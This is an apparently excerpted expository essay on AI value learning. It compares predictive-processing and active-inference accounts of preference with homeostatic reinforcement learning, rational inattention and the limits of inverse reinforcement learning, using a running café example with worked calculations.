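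Armstrong doesn't think the system would be uncovering preferences that already existed. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong 2019) holds that when people say an agent has certain preferences, they are interpreting the agent, not stating a fact about the world. A commenter replied that there are many ways to map temperatures onto numbers, including some that give hotter things lower numbers, yet some things really are hotter than others. This is a good reply to anyone who infers from the many possible utility functions that there is no fact about what an agent prefers. But Armstrong's programme needs only the weaker claim that an observer without human empathy would not separate people's wants from their mistakes the way people do.

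The weak point of his procedure is the top level. As *Some Comments* points out, people often say things about how to reason over their preferences that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. But the same post gives a reason to doubt Worley's approach. Human values appear only in a narrow range of descriptions, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. Today, "healthy" and a list of what each organ should be doing describe much the same outcomes. If people could become cyborgs, someone who wanted to be healthy might choose to, but the list would rule it out. A system that learned only the signals in Ana's neurons could make a similar mistake. By the time of AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong was working on how concepts carry over when people's understanding of the world changes, as the concept of energy survived relativity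 in an altered form.

### Curiosity, habit and expectation

The most sustained criticism of Worley's 2019 post came from the alignment researcher Abram Demski in the comments. He pointed out that engineers who train AI systems by trial and error often reward them for reaching unpredictable states, because this makes the systems explore. An agent that disliked prediction error might still learn, but less than one that sought it out, and there was also evolutionary pressure towards curiosity.

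Jessica Taylor, another commenter, similarly pointed out that children and creative work can be unpredictable and good, while solitary confinement is predictable and bad. She asked what would falsify the theory if these cases did not.

Worley answered that one control system might monitor how much error the others report. If the amount falls below a set point, the system sends its own negative signal, which people feel as restlessness. Demski replied that all the other systems would act to avoid error and would outweigh this one. For example, suppose café A brings Ana a prediction error of 1 and a new café an error of 4, and her curiosity system has a set point of 3. If she minimises the error plus w times the distance from that set point, the total is 1 + 2w for A and 4 + w for the new café. She tries the new café only if w is greater than 3, so the curiosity system has to count more than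 three times as much as the error minimisation it is supposed to serve.

Demski admitted that he was overstating the point, because people don't seek as much prediction error as possible. They dislike television static and enjoy music that sets up a pattern and then breaks it. He thought curiosity more likely follows how fast predictions improve, and even that is hard to model as a wish for less error.

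Demski also argued that observers can easily see a love of predictability where there is none. Almost any agent that has learned its surroundings will repeat the actions that work and return to the same states, whatever it wants. He often eats the same foods, for example, because he likes them, not because they are familiar. Likewise, Ana's hundred visits to café A are poor evidence that she goes there for certainty.

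His remaining objection was that people treat wanting and expecting differently. If Ana expects a free table, she brings her laptop and plans her morning around it. If she only wants one, she leaves early and thinks about what to do if the café is full. Worley suggested that people use two names because they notice goals through the actions that follow and beliefs through inner experience, but he wasn't satisfied with this answer. Demski replied that goals and beliefs combine to produce action, and that either can be close to action or far from it. For example, someone can have a goal too remote to act on or a belief that makes them jump.

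### Predictions that never update

Worley's main defence was that a "prediction", as he uses the word, need not be a forecast. Evolution may have fixed some predictions so firmly that they rarely change, which would stop people from retreating to a dark room where nothing surprises them. In support, Worley cites the neuroscientist Karl Friston, whose work includes a similar idea. Alexander (2018), in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, illustrates Friston's idea with hunger. The brain "predicts" a mouth full of delicious food, registers an error when there is none, and removes the error by getting the person to eat.

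Demski found it strange to call this a prediction. Many animals get far less sex or sugar than would satisfy them, and evolution set the levels that would satisfy them because those levels led to offspring, not because they were accurate. He also doubted that the mechanism would work, because a system that learns from prediction error adjusts its predictions to fit its input. Freezing one of the predictions would probably produce a stubborn false belief, and some other part of the system would have to plan how to make the world match it. One commenter thought this went slightly too far, because a person who expects to hear "Happy Birthday" is implicitly predicting the next thirty seconds, so the error signal can carry a little information about the future.

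For clarity, another commenter suggested calling the model a prediction when the system changes it to fit the world, and an intention or set point when the system changes the world to fit the model. Worley was happy to talk of set points. He also told Demski that he increasingly seemed to have ordinary control systems in mind, only some of which learn by predicting.

This concession removes most of what was distinctive in the original claim. The idea that the brain contains layers of control systems survives, and Demski saw some merit in it. The idea that good and bad feelings register distance from a set point also survives, though the evidence for it is thin. Worley relied partly on meditation and on Buddhist psychology, in which every sensation has a positive, negative or neutral tone. Demski replied that people have no direct access to most of their neural circuits, so their reports needn't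 match the signals inside each circuit.

The proposal fails to explain what people want. Thermostats set to 18 and 22 degrees both reduce error, and we can tell which room will be warmer only from the settings. Worley valued his theory for its simplicity, but a full account would have to list set points for food, company, variety and much else, and that list might be nearly as long as a list of preferences.

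The revised theory also reintroduces something fixed, because the set points never update. Ana's taste in cafés could still change, but it would derive from a stable base, as in Stigler and Becker's theory. That base would consist of settings left by evolution rather than tastes.

### Would a predictive machine share human values?

Predictive processing is the theory that the brain works by predicting its input and reducing the errors in its predictions. Ratoff (2021) argues in *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* that future general AI will have the same architecture, whether because developers choose it, because it is the easiest to build or because nothing else can support general intelligence. He concludes that such systems would come to share people's moral motivations, including valuing humanity as an end, whatever motivations they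 began with.

Beren Millidge, who works on neuroscience and machine learning, published a rebuttal in 2022. On his reading, the argument is that a system that acts as it predicts people would act should be safe, because most of the human behaviour in its data is fairly moral and includes few attempts to take over the world. He accepts this for a pure imitator. But a pure imitator would behave like an average human, and people want superintelligence to do things that humans can't.

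He also argues that the architecture does not determine the goal. If errors follow a bell curve around a value μ, a system that minimises the squared error (x − μ)² also maximises the probability of its data. The system imitates people if μ is what a person would do, but the same procedure can pursue any state of the world that the designer wants if μ is set to that state. Mathematically, a prior probability distribution over states of the world can serve as a utility function. Developers already do something similar when they use RLHF to train a text predictor to produce high-scoring outputs.

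The same flexibility is a problem for Worley. If any goal can be written as a prediction, finding that people have a particular goal is no evidence that goals come from prediction.

### Which signals to serve

Even a correct account of how preferences arise would not settle what an AI system should do for people. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, treats the choice of which values to encode as a separate, normative part of the alignment problem. *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* gives a case where this distinction matters. Someone whose brain strongly predicts failure and suffering may bring them about because this reduces her prediction error, and an AI system designed to reduce that error would help her fail.

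A commenter on Worley's 2019 post raised a similar worry about heroin. If what matters is a brain state, a system might conclude that everyone wants the drug, unless it also learns which changes in the world people normally care about. Worley replied that the brain must compute every concern a person has, including concerns about the world, so a theory of the brain leaves nothing out. But the woman's expectation of failure and her wish to be rid of it are both in her brain, so someone with a complete record of its signals would still have to decide which to act on. Worley grants in the post that nobody can resolve conflicts between values without normative assumptions. He hoped to find assumptions tied closely to basic physical observations, but it is hard to see how any such observation could favour the wish over the expectation.

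Armstrong's procedure gives an answer in her case. Her wish is a preference about her own mind, so the system would take it up before her more immediate impulses. This works only if the person has such a wish. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad think it is far from obvious that human preferences are the right target for AI, since some people are sociopaths or sadists. A sadist who is content to be one has no higher-level wish for the system to start from.

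## Formal models that compute preferences from predictions

Worley described his proposal in words, but other researchers have built mathematical models in which an agent's choices follow from its predictions. Anyone can check which quantities such a model derives and which the modeller had to supply. The supplied quantities matter most for value learning because they stay fixed while the agent's other preferences change.

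### Expected free energy

The most developed of these models is active inference, which grew out of Karl Friston's work. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) explains a version in which the agent never sees the true state of the world. It receives outcomes, such as the taste of a coffee, and infers the state from them. The surprise of an outcome o is −ln P(o), so an outcome with a probability of one half has a surprise of 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 4.6. Calculating P(o) exactly would mean summing over every state that might have produced o, which usually takes too much computation. The agent instead lowers its variational free energy, which is never smaller than the surprise.

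To choose, the agent also needs a quantity for outcomes that haven't happened yet. For each plan it computes an expected free energy, G, and it favours plans with a low G:

G = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the distance between the outcomes the agent expects from the plan and the outcomes it prefers. Both are probability distributions, and the measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match. Ambiguity is the uncertainty about outcomes that would remain even if the agent knew the state of the world. The total uncertainty about an outcome, less this remainder, is what the outcome can teach the agent about the state. Rearranging the terms therefore gives a second form of the same quantity:

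G = −(expected information gain) − (expected log preference)

Suppose Ana's preferred outcomes are a good coffee with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2. She knows that café A's coffee is good 70% of the time, and more visits wouldn't improve that forecast. Café B is new. She thinks its coffee is either always good or always bad, with probability 0.5 each.

| | Risk | Ambiguity | Information gain | Minus expected log preference | G |
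|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café A | 0.028 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| Café B, untried | 0.223 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.916 | 0.223 |
| Café B, if good | 0.223 | 0 | 0 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Café B, if bad | 1.609 | 0 | 0 | 1.609 | 1.609 |

The expected log preference is 0.7·ln 0.8 + 0.3·ln 0.2, or −0.639, for café A and −0.916 for café B. But Ana would learn from one cup which kind of café B is, an information gain of ln 2, or 0.693. B therefore has the lower G, and she tries it. If the coffee is bad, B's G rises to 1.609 and she goes back to A. Her ranking of the cafés has changed, though her preferences over good and bad coffee are still 0.8 and 0.2.

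Ana's first coffee at B is harder to predict than one at A, but she goes to B because a visit can remove the uncertainty there, whereas the uncertainty at A is permanent. So she isn't avoiding surprise in the everyday sense.

Agents in these models usually choose by a softmax rule applied to −G. With the scale set to 1, Ana would try B with a probability of about 60%, and after a bad cup she would choose A with a probability of about 73%. An observer who fitted a utility function to each period would find B better by 0.42 before the bad cup and A better by 0.97 after it. Her liking for good coffee over bad is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in this model, which differs from both of the observer's numbers.

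That last step follows Sajid and colleagues, who treat the preferred outcomes as a softmax function of utility. In this model, Ana's preference between cafés is derived, and her preference between good and bad coffee is an input.

Ana's preferred odds of good to bad coffee also determine how much she values information relative to good coffee. If those odds were more than 32 to 1, instead of 4 to 1, she would stay at A. Someone who chose 0.8 only to record that she likes good coffee would therefore also have set how curious she is, without meaning to.

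### Is the curiosity derived?

Ana can have reason to try café B even if she doesn't value information for its own sake. If she has 30 mornings ahead of her and cares only about how many good coffees she gets, staying at A gives her 21 on average. Trying B once, then staying if it is good and returning to A if it isn't, gives her about 25. The two theories predict different choices on her last morning in town. Someone who cares only about good coffees goes to A, where the chance of getting one is 70% rather than 50%. An agent minimising G still goes to B for the information, even though it has no later mornings on which to use it.

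Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, accept that expected free energy requires an agent to seek information beyond what its task needs. Their leading example is a gambling machine with three arms. One of the outer arms pays and the other costs money, and a player who has pulled one can't switch. The middle arm only reveals which is which. They say that the game confounds players who go by expected payoff, because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff. That is true only of sequences fixed in advance. A player who plans to pull the middle arm and then act on what it reveals expects to win more than one who guesses, even if the player places no value on information for its own sake. The "sophisticated" agent they go on to build also plans ahead in this way.

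Curiosity also may not follow from minimising free energy. Sajid and colleagues mention in a footnote that free energy can be extended to future outcomes in other ways. Beren Millidge and co-workers proposed one that removes the ambiguity term. Ana would then stay at A, because only risk would count and A's risk is 0.028, against 0.223 for B. Sajid and colleagues keep the term because they want to model curious agents. That is a sensible reason to choose a model, but it means they partly built in the agent's wish to reduce uncertainty.

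### The dark room problem

An agent that acts to reduce surprise won't necessarily find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because surprise depends on the agent's model. This answer to the dark-room problem is now standard. Thornton, Friston and Clark discussed the problem in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher, in which the physicist gives this answer. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* formally distinguishes the entropy of an agent's states, H(S), from their entropy given a model, H(S|m). If Ana's model assigns a probability of 0.01 to sitting in the dark at noon, every noon she spends there has a surprise of 4.6, however little happens. The same room would be unsurprising to some cave animals, which have evolved to expect darkness.

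This answer puts preferences into the agent's priors, the probabilities it starts from. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* shows that an agent that minimises free energy ends up with an accurate picture of its surroundings if its priors contain no preferences, and ends up getting what it prefers if they do.

The information theorist in the conversation finds the answer circular. If the agent's model can contain anything, then every behaviour reduces surprise relative to some model, and the principle is true by definition. The principle has content if the model can contain nothing beyond the data, but it then implies that every agent will go to the dark room.

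In *The Dark Room Problem*, the psychologists Sun and Firestone compare the claim that people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave with B. F. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all behaviour. When Noam Chomsky pointed to people who talk to themselves or make music alone, Skinner said they were reinforcing themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so elastic that it explained nothing, and Sun and Firestone think the same of the claim about dark rooms. Appealing to hunger doesn't help, since a person lying in the dark can predict it perfectly well. They quote the philosopher Colin Klein's example of such a prediction, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". In *What do predictive coders want?*, Klein argues that the proposed solutions to the problem either fit the evidence badly or demand too much computation.

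In *Controlled Optimism*, one of two replies that followed, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue that agents make optimistic predictions, for example that their blood sugar will stay normal through a famine, and then act to make them true. They add that a prediction works as a goal when the agent holds it with high precision, meaning great confidence. Some bodily predictions have high precision from birth, while other predictions gain it through habit or from parents and peers. Predictions can also lose precision. When a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths finds that she isn't, what was a goal may become an ordinary belief about herself.

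If that is right, no fixed line separates preferences from beliefs, and value learning can't assume that it will find one. But Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, point out that a prediction is optimistic only if it is about something the person wants. An optimistic ascetic expects a day of solitary meditation, and an optimistic host expects a feast. They also raise the opposite case of someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight and may bring less cash to prove herself wrong. If predictions made themselves come true, her prediction would lead her to drink too much.

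The equations contain an answer to the second objection, but that answer supports the first. Expected free energy contains two distributions, one for what Ana expects if she follows a plan and one for what she prefers. She can expect to drink too much if she brings her cash, prefer not to, and so choose to leave it at home. The model can handle pessimism because it separates what a psychologist would ordinarily call belief and desire. Calling both predictions doesn't remove the distinction. Demski had made much the same complaint about Worley's use of "prediction".

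The other reply relies on information gain. Seth, Millidge and colleagues, in *Curious Inferences*, argue that an agent which minimises prediction error over a long period has to explore now to predict better later, so it leaves the room. They think such models make testable predictions, about eye movements for example, while the free energy principle itself is a framework that nobody should expect to test. Sun and Firestone answer that this argument doesn't specify how long the period is. They mention a terminally ill patient who finally takes the trip she always wanted, and people who replay a favourite song they know by heart, though neither activity is likely to improve anyone's later predictions.

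*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) describes an agent that has to derive its preferences from its own model of the world. The agent prefers events that are already likely under its model, so minimising expected free energy would keep it repeating what it can predict, which is the dark room problem again. Adjusting a scaling parameter avoids this by making the agent pick actions likely to improve its model. This makes the agent curious, but still gives it no reason to want a particular outcome, such as good coffee.

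### Learning the priors

Sajid and colleagues describe agents that learn their preference distributions from experience, coming to prefer the outcomes they find they can achieve. A simple way to do this is to keep a count for each outcome. Suppose Ana starts with one count for good coffee and one for bad, so that she prefers neither. The only café in reach serves bad coffee, and after ten visits her counts are 1 for good and 11 for bad. Her preference distribution now gives good coffee a probability of 1/12 and bad coffee 11/12. When an excellent café opens, its G is 2.48, compared with 0.09 for the bad one, so she keeps going to the bad one.

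Sajid and colleagues saw something similar in FrozenLake, a standard test in which an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. Agents that learned their own preferences could settle into behaviour that minimised reward, and some came to seek out the holes. On their view, this isn't a malfunction, because what counts as rewarding depends on the agent. It is also a clear formal case of an adaptive preference. Ana's preference is like that of Elster's fox, except that hers would persist even after the fence was removed.

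Here the preference for one outcome over another is derived, which it was not in the café example. What remains fixed is the rule for counting, the starting counts and the list of outcomes that the agent can tell apart. The result depends heavily on where the agent happened to begin. Had Ana's first ten coffees been good, the same rule would have given her the opposite taste. (Designers can also fit the distribution to expert behaviour, as Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021), in *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, do, which is inverse reinforcement learning under another name.)

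### Soft, hard and shaped preferences

Most active inference agents don't learn their preferences. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, observe that someone generally has to specify the preference distribution in advance, and that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how. The paper compares hard and soft preferences, each with and without shaping. A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one state, while a soft preference spreads it over several. Shaping gives the agent a separate preference for each time step, leading it towards the goal in stages.

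Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each kind to cross a nine-tile grid between opposite corners. Only 6 of the 256 possible four-move sequences end at the goal. With hard, shaped preferences, every agent reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With unshaped preferences, in most episodes at least 60% of the agents succeeded, and agents with soft goals did slightly better than those with hard ones. These agents also learned more about the grid and discovered all six routes. Although the environment is tiny, the experiment shows that two agents with the same final goal can behave quite differently because of how a designer specified it.

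The unshaped agents also sometimes rated routes that missed the goal above routes that reached it. Most of these overrated routes were ones they had seldom tried. This happens because of the risk term. Suppose the preference distribution puts 0.92 on the goal and 0.01 on each of the other eight tiles. Being certain of landing on a wrong tile has a risk of 4.6, but considering all nine tiles equally likely has a risk of only 1.9. A familiar route that crosses three wrong tiles before reaching the goal therefore has a total risk of about 13.9 over four moves, while an entirely unknown route has a total of about 7.6. An observer who saw an agent take the unknown route might well conclude that it preferred the destination, even though the agent could not predict where the route led.

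Torresan and colleagues conclude that choosing a preference distribution amounts to designing a reward function. If so, the question of where the reward function comes from applies equally to active inference.

### Reward as a return to balance

Homeostatic reinforcement learning gives a partial answer for bodily needs. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed it in 2014, in a paper on combining the pursuit of reward with physiological stability. The body has set points for variables such as temperature and energy. The further these variables are from their set points, the stronger the agent's drive, D. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

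reward = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose Ana's set point for energy is 10 and her drive is the square of her distance from it. An éclair adds 4 units of energy and an oatcake adds 2.

| Ana's energy | Drive before | Reward from the éclair | Reward from the oatcake | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 36 − 4 = 32 | 36 − 16 = 20 | éclair |
| 8 | 4 | 4 − 4 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 | oatcake |

Her preference between the cakes reverses during the day even though the set point stays the same. In Dietrich and List's model, a similar reversal required different properties to become salient. Here it follows from a quantity a doctor could measure, so the explanation is much easier to test.

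Discounting keeps such an agent from starving itself for the pleasure of eating afterwards. If Ana lets her energy fall from 8 to 4, she loses 32 units of reward, and she gets the same 32 back when she returns to 8. If she returns one step later and discounts each step of delay by a factor of 0.9, the gain is worth only 28.8 at the start, so she loses 3.2 overall. Keramati and Gutkin proved more generally that, with discounting, maximising reward is the same as minimising deviation from the set points over time.

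The model derives the value of food, and changes in that value, from a few fixed settings. But it would need a separate set point for Ana's love of quiet and for each of her other tastes, which was also the problem with Worley's revised theory. Hunger can also be modelled as part of either the person or the world. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, remarks that a modeller can treat it as part of the environment's state. "Éclair when hungry" and "éclair when full" are then different outcomes, and a single unchanging reward function covers both.

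### Goals chosen for the progress they promise

Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, asks how an agent picks its goals in the first place. In his model each goal g is a state, with a reward of 1 for being in it and 0 otherwise. V(s) is the discounted reward the agent will in fact collect on average if it pursues g from state s, and V̂(s) is its own estimate of V(s). At each step the agent compares what it got with what it expected. The difference is the reward prediction error:

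δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, which is less than 1, is the discount factor. The agent favours goals for which the discounted sum of future errors, U, is large:

U = average of (δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …)

Most of this sum cancels. The first error contributes +γV̂(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contributes −γV̂(s₁). The same happens at every later step. Only the rewards and the very first estimate survive, and the discounted rewards average out to V, which leaves

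U(s) = V(s) − V̂(s)

So the agent is drawn to goals that will go better than it thinks. Suppose Ana is considering three.

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour a perfect flat white, before practising | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Pour a perfect flat white, once mastered | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Juggle | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Win a chess title | 0.05 | 0.3 | −0.25 |

Ana begins with coffee. As she improves, her estimate catches up with her results, U falls to zero, and she moves on to juggling. An agent that maximised V would keep making coffee forever. Gershman also offers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, in which mastered goals keep some of their appeal. With α at 0.2, the mastered coffee scores 0.16, so Ana still turns to juggling, which scores 0.32. Once she has mastered juggling too, juggling's score drops to 0.08 and she returns to coffee.

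A system that learns from behaviour might watch Ana practise for a month, infer that she values flat whites above everything and arrange a lifetime of them, even though that goal had already stopped motivating her.

One difficulty with the model is that, to choose by U, Ana must anticipate which goals will exceed her estimate. If she can do that, it is unclear why she hasn't already raised the estimate. An agent whose V̂ used everything it knew would never expect a goal to exceed it. Gershman's derivation holds V̂ fixed, or nearly so, while the errors add up. This keeps the mathematics consistent, but it also implies that some part of the agent has information that V̂ leaves out. Gershman says the framework is not yet a working algorithm.

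Gershman's evidence is suggestive. People often prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising series adds up to less, and the prediction error on the way to a goal is roughly the rate at which things are improving. In an experiment by Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz, four- and five-year-olds entered a room with pencils fixed to the wall, some within easy reach and others reachable only by jumping. Most of the children told to fetch a pencil took an easy one, while those invited to make a game of it tended to jump. Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable and more informative results. The experiment fits his model but doesn't test it, because jumping is also fun and nobody measured what the children expected.

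Gershman's agent and Worley's respond to surprise in opposite ways. If Ana's usual coffee is unexpectedly superb, the sensory prediction error is large, which should feel bad on Worley's original account. But the reward prediction error is positive, so Gershman's agent would seek it out. An unexpectedly foul coffee might be just as big a sensory surprise, but its reward prediction error is negative, so Gershman's agent would not seek it out. Gershman notes that agents built to seek error of either sign can spend a lot of time in unpleasant states, and that agents drawn to sensory error itself get stuck wherever the world is unpredictable. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and others avoided this second problem by rewarding the decline of error, which is close to what Demski thought human curiosity follows.

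Gershman's agent will leave the dark room without a prior against darkness. Once it knows the room, V equals V̂ there, and any goal with a positive U is enough to make it leave. The agent still needs a list of possible goals, a value for α and, above all, the rule that progress is what counts. Ana's goals change, but that rule stays fixed. Gershman points out that any two-level model of this sort can be rewritten with one fixed reward function if the state includes the agent's internal condition, including V̂. An observer who saw only Ana's actions would infer a series of different reward functions, but could explain the whole series with one if given access to her estimates.

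### When information has a price

Uncertainty shapes choices differently in rational inattention, a model from economics. People would like to know more about their options, but attention takes effort, so they choose to stay partly ignorant. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed in 2015 that this model leads to the softmax rule.

Let vᵢ be the value of option i on a given day. The person doesn't know the values but can study the options as closely as she likes before choosing, at a cost of λ for each unit of information that her choice reflects. She picks the choice probabilities P(i|v) that maximise

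average value of the chosen option − λ × information

The information is the average of ln[P(i|v)/Pᵢ], where Pᵢ is how often she chooses option i across all days. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one option to another can't help, so vᵢ − λ·ln[P(i|v)/Pᵢ] must be the same for every option she ever chooses. Solving for the probabilities gives

P(i|v) = Pᵢ·exp(vᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ Pⱼ·exp(vⱼ/λ)

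If the options look alike in advance, every Pᵢ is equal and cancels, leaving the ordinary softmax rule with β = 1/λ. The noise in someone's choices then reflects how much effort attention takes, with no need to assume random errors or hidden changes of mood.

When the options don't look alike in advance, the Pᵢ stay in the formula and affect what an observer infers. Suppose that each morning one of Ana's two cafés has the better barista, and that 62.5% of the time it is A. The better coffee is worth 1 to her and the other 0. If λ is 0.91, exp(1/λ) is 3, and her best policy is to choose A 90% of the time when A is better and 50% of the time when B is. Overall she chooses A 75% of the time, as before. An observer who applied the plain softmax rule would infer a utility difference of 1.10, but A's average advantage in the same units is only 0.27. The rest arises because Ana expects A to be better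 and so doesn't look very hard.

If both cafés began posting the barista's name online, Ana could check without effort, and A's share would fall to 62.5%. If instead the better barista were at A on 75% of mornings or more, she would stop checking and always go there, and nobody could tell from her choices that B was sometimes better. Matějka and McKay's version also fixes a fault in the plain rule. When B opens an identical second branch, Ana splits her visits to B between the two and goes to A as often as before.

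The cost of information explains how noisy Ana's choices are and part of their lean towards A, but not why the better coffee is worth 1 to her and the other 0. Matějka and McKay take those values as given, as the builders of an active inference agent usually do with its preferred outcomes.

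## What behaviour reveals about a reward function

Rational inattention and active inference take values as given, but someone who wants to help a real person has to infer her values from what she does. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the full set of reward functions under which a given policy, a rule that specifies an action for each state, is optimal. There are always many such functions. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it is compatible with anything Ana might do.

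### What a perfectly rational agent leaves open

Suppose for now that Ana never makes a mistake. As with utilities, adding a constant to every reward or doubling them all leaves the same policy best, so an assistant could safely use any of these versions. (Adding a constant can matter if she is able to make the series of steps longer or shorter.)

Reward shaping causes more trouble. Take any function h that gives each state a number. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that an observer can replace the reward R with

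R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ·h(s′) − h(s)

without changing what the agent does. Here γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state, averaged over the possibilities if there are several. Over a series of steps the h terms cancel, much as the estimates did in Gershman's model. All that survives is a term for the starting state, which no choice can affect.

Suppose Ana can take tram 1 to café A or tram 2 to café B, with no discounting. Let h be 1 at home and at café A, and 0 at café B and once she has left.

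| | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Take tram 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take tram 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Sit in café A | 1 | 0 |
| Sit in café B | 0 | 0 |

Under either reward function, taking tram 1 earns 1 more reward than tram 2, so Ana takes it every morning. But R describes someone who likes café A, and R′ describes someone who dislikes tram 2. If the tram company swaps the routes, the person described by R switches to tram 2, while the person described by R′ stays on tram 1 and ends up at café B.

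A reward function can therefore fit behaviour perfectly in one environment and fail in the next. Rawat and Rust describe an experiment in which Justin Fu and co-workers trained a simulated four-legged ant to imitate an expert. The ant failed completely when they disabled two of its legs. An ant trained with a reward estimated separately from the shaping terms developed a new crawling gait. Fu's team proved that this separation works if the outcome of every action is certain and the reward depends only on the state. R depends only on the state, unlike R′, but real people may well care how they get to a café, in which case their reward depends on more than the state.

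### One formula, several readings

Economists have worked on the same inference problem since the 1980s, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields derived the same softmax formula in different ways. Economists use the familiar reading in which Ana always takes the best option but nobody else sees her moods. In the version now common in machine learning, the agent gets a bonus for spreading its choices, measured by their entropy. This bonus equals the average benefit Ana gets from responding to her moods in the economists' version. Rawat and Rust find the economists' reading more natural, because it is unclear why anyone should care how random their own policy is. Other researchers, such as Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir in 2007, treat the randomness as error.

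For an assistant, the choice of interpretation can matter more than the numbers. Ana goes to A three times out of four, so with β = 1 and B's utility set to 0, A's utility is 1.10. An assistant could decide to send her to A every day.

| Why Ana sometimes goes to B | Average value when she chooses | Average value if always sent to A | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moods that nobody else sees | 1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
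| A taste for randomness | 1.39 | 1.10 | −0.29 |
| Slips | 0.82 | 1.10 | +0.27 |

Her choices are identical in all three cases. If she is making slips, she gets 1.10 on three mornings in four, which averages 0.82, and the assistant helps her. If she is responding to her moods, her visits to B are good choices. Her average is then ln(3 + 1), or 1.39, and the assistant makes her worse off.

### Buying an answer with assumptions

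Ana's choice probabilities reveal only differences in total value:

ln[P(a|s)/P(a′|s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]/σ

Q(s, a) is what she can expect in total if she takes action a in state s and chooses well afterwards, and σ is the scale of the noise, or 1/β. To get from these differences to a reward for each action, researchers usually take the discount factor as known and assume that the person's beliefs match the real probabilities. They also need the reward of one action in every state, which serves as an anchor. Peter Lee and co-workers, for example, studied readers of serial fiction and assumed that a reader who gives up gets zero from then on. There are then as many unknown rewards as independent choice probabilities, and the solution is unique. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor still fits the choices perfectly, but its rewards are wrong and its forecasts may be too.

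They use what they call a trivial estimator to show that a perfect fit proves little. It sets the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. For Ana, this gives −0.29 for café A and −1.39 for café B, and these rewards reproduce her choices exactly. But in a longer series of choices, the estimator's rewards are shaped, like R′, because each one already includes the value of everything the action leads to.

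An observer who knows the reward can infer beliefs instead. Axel Anderson and co-workers could estimate what professional tennis players believe about their serves because they could reasonably assume that a server wants to win the game. With Ana, the observer knows neither her rewards nor her beliefs and has to assume something about one to infer the other.

Haoyang Cao and co-workers proved that an observer can identify an agent's reward up to a constant by watching it act in two environments whose workings differ enough. In the tram example, watching Ana for a single morning after the routes change is enough to distinguish R from R′. But the proof assumes that the reward is the same in both environments. If Ana's tastes depend on her surroundings, her behaviour in each environment reflects a different set of tastes, and the observer can't combine the two sets of observations to identify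 a single reward.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

Real people plan badly, forget things and act on impulse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent these failings with a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. An observer who sees a policy π has to find a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner returns that policy when given that reward function.

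For the proof, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π. Even an observer who knew what Ana would do in every possible situation could not rule out that she hates coffee.

More data can't solve this problem because the observer already knows the whole policy. Watching a rational agent in enough environments can, however, resolve the ambiguity from shaping. The potential loss is also large. Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and an assistant with no idea of Ana's tastes has to choose a café for her. If it picks A and she loathes A and loves B, it loses 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average. In a closely related setting, Tom Everitt and co-workers had proved generally that no policy can guarantee a loss below half of the worst case.

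Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't help us rule out such a planner, however implausible it seems. Scientists always face many theories that fit the data, and they ordinarily choose among them by preferring the simple ones.

Suppose Ana goes to café B whenever her last three visits were to A, and otherwise goes to A. Three pairs that fit this rule are very easy to construct.

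| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows her rule whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing, and her visits are mere habit |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever her rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever her rule prescribes, 0 for anything else | She always does the thing she least wants |

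If an assistant accepted the indifferent reading, it would see no reason to do anything for her. If it accepted the greedy reading, it would help her repeat every habit she has, including those she wants to break. If it accepted the anti-greedy reading, it would try to stop her from doing whatever she was about to do.

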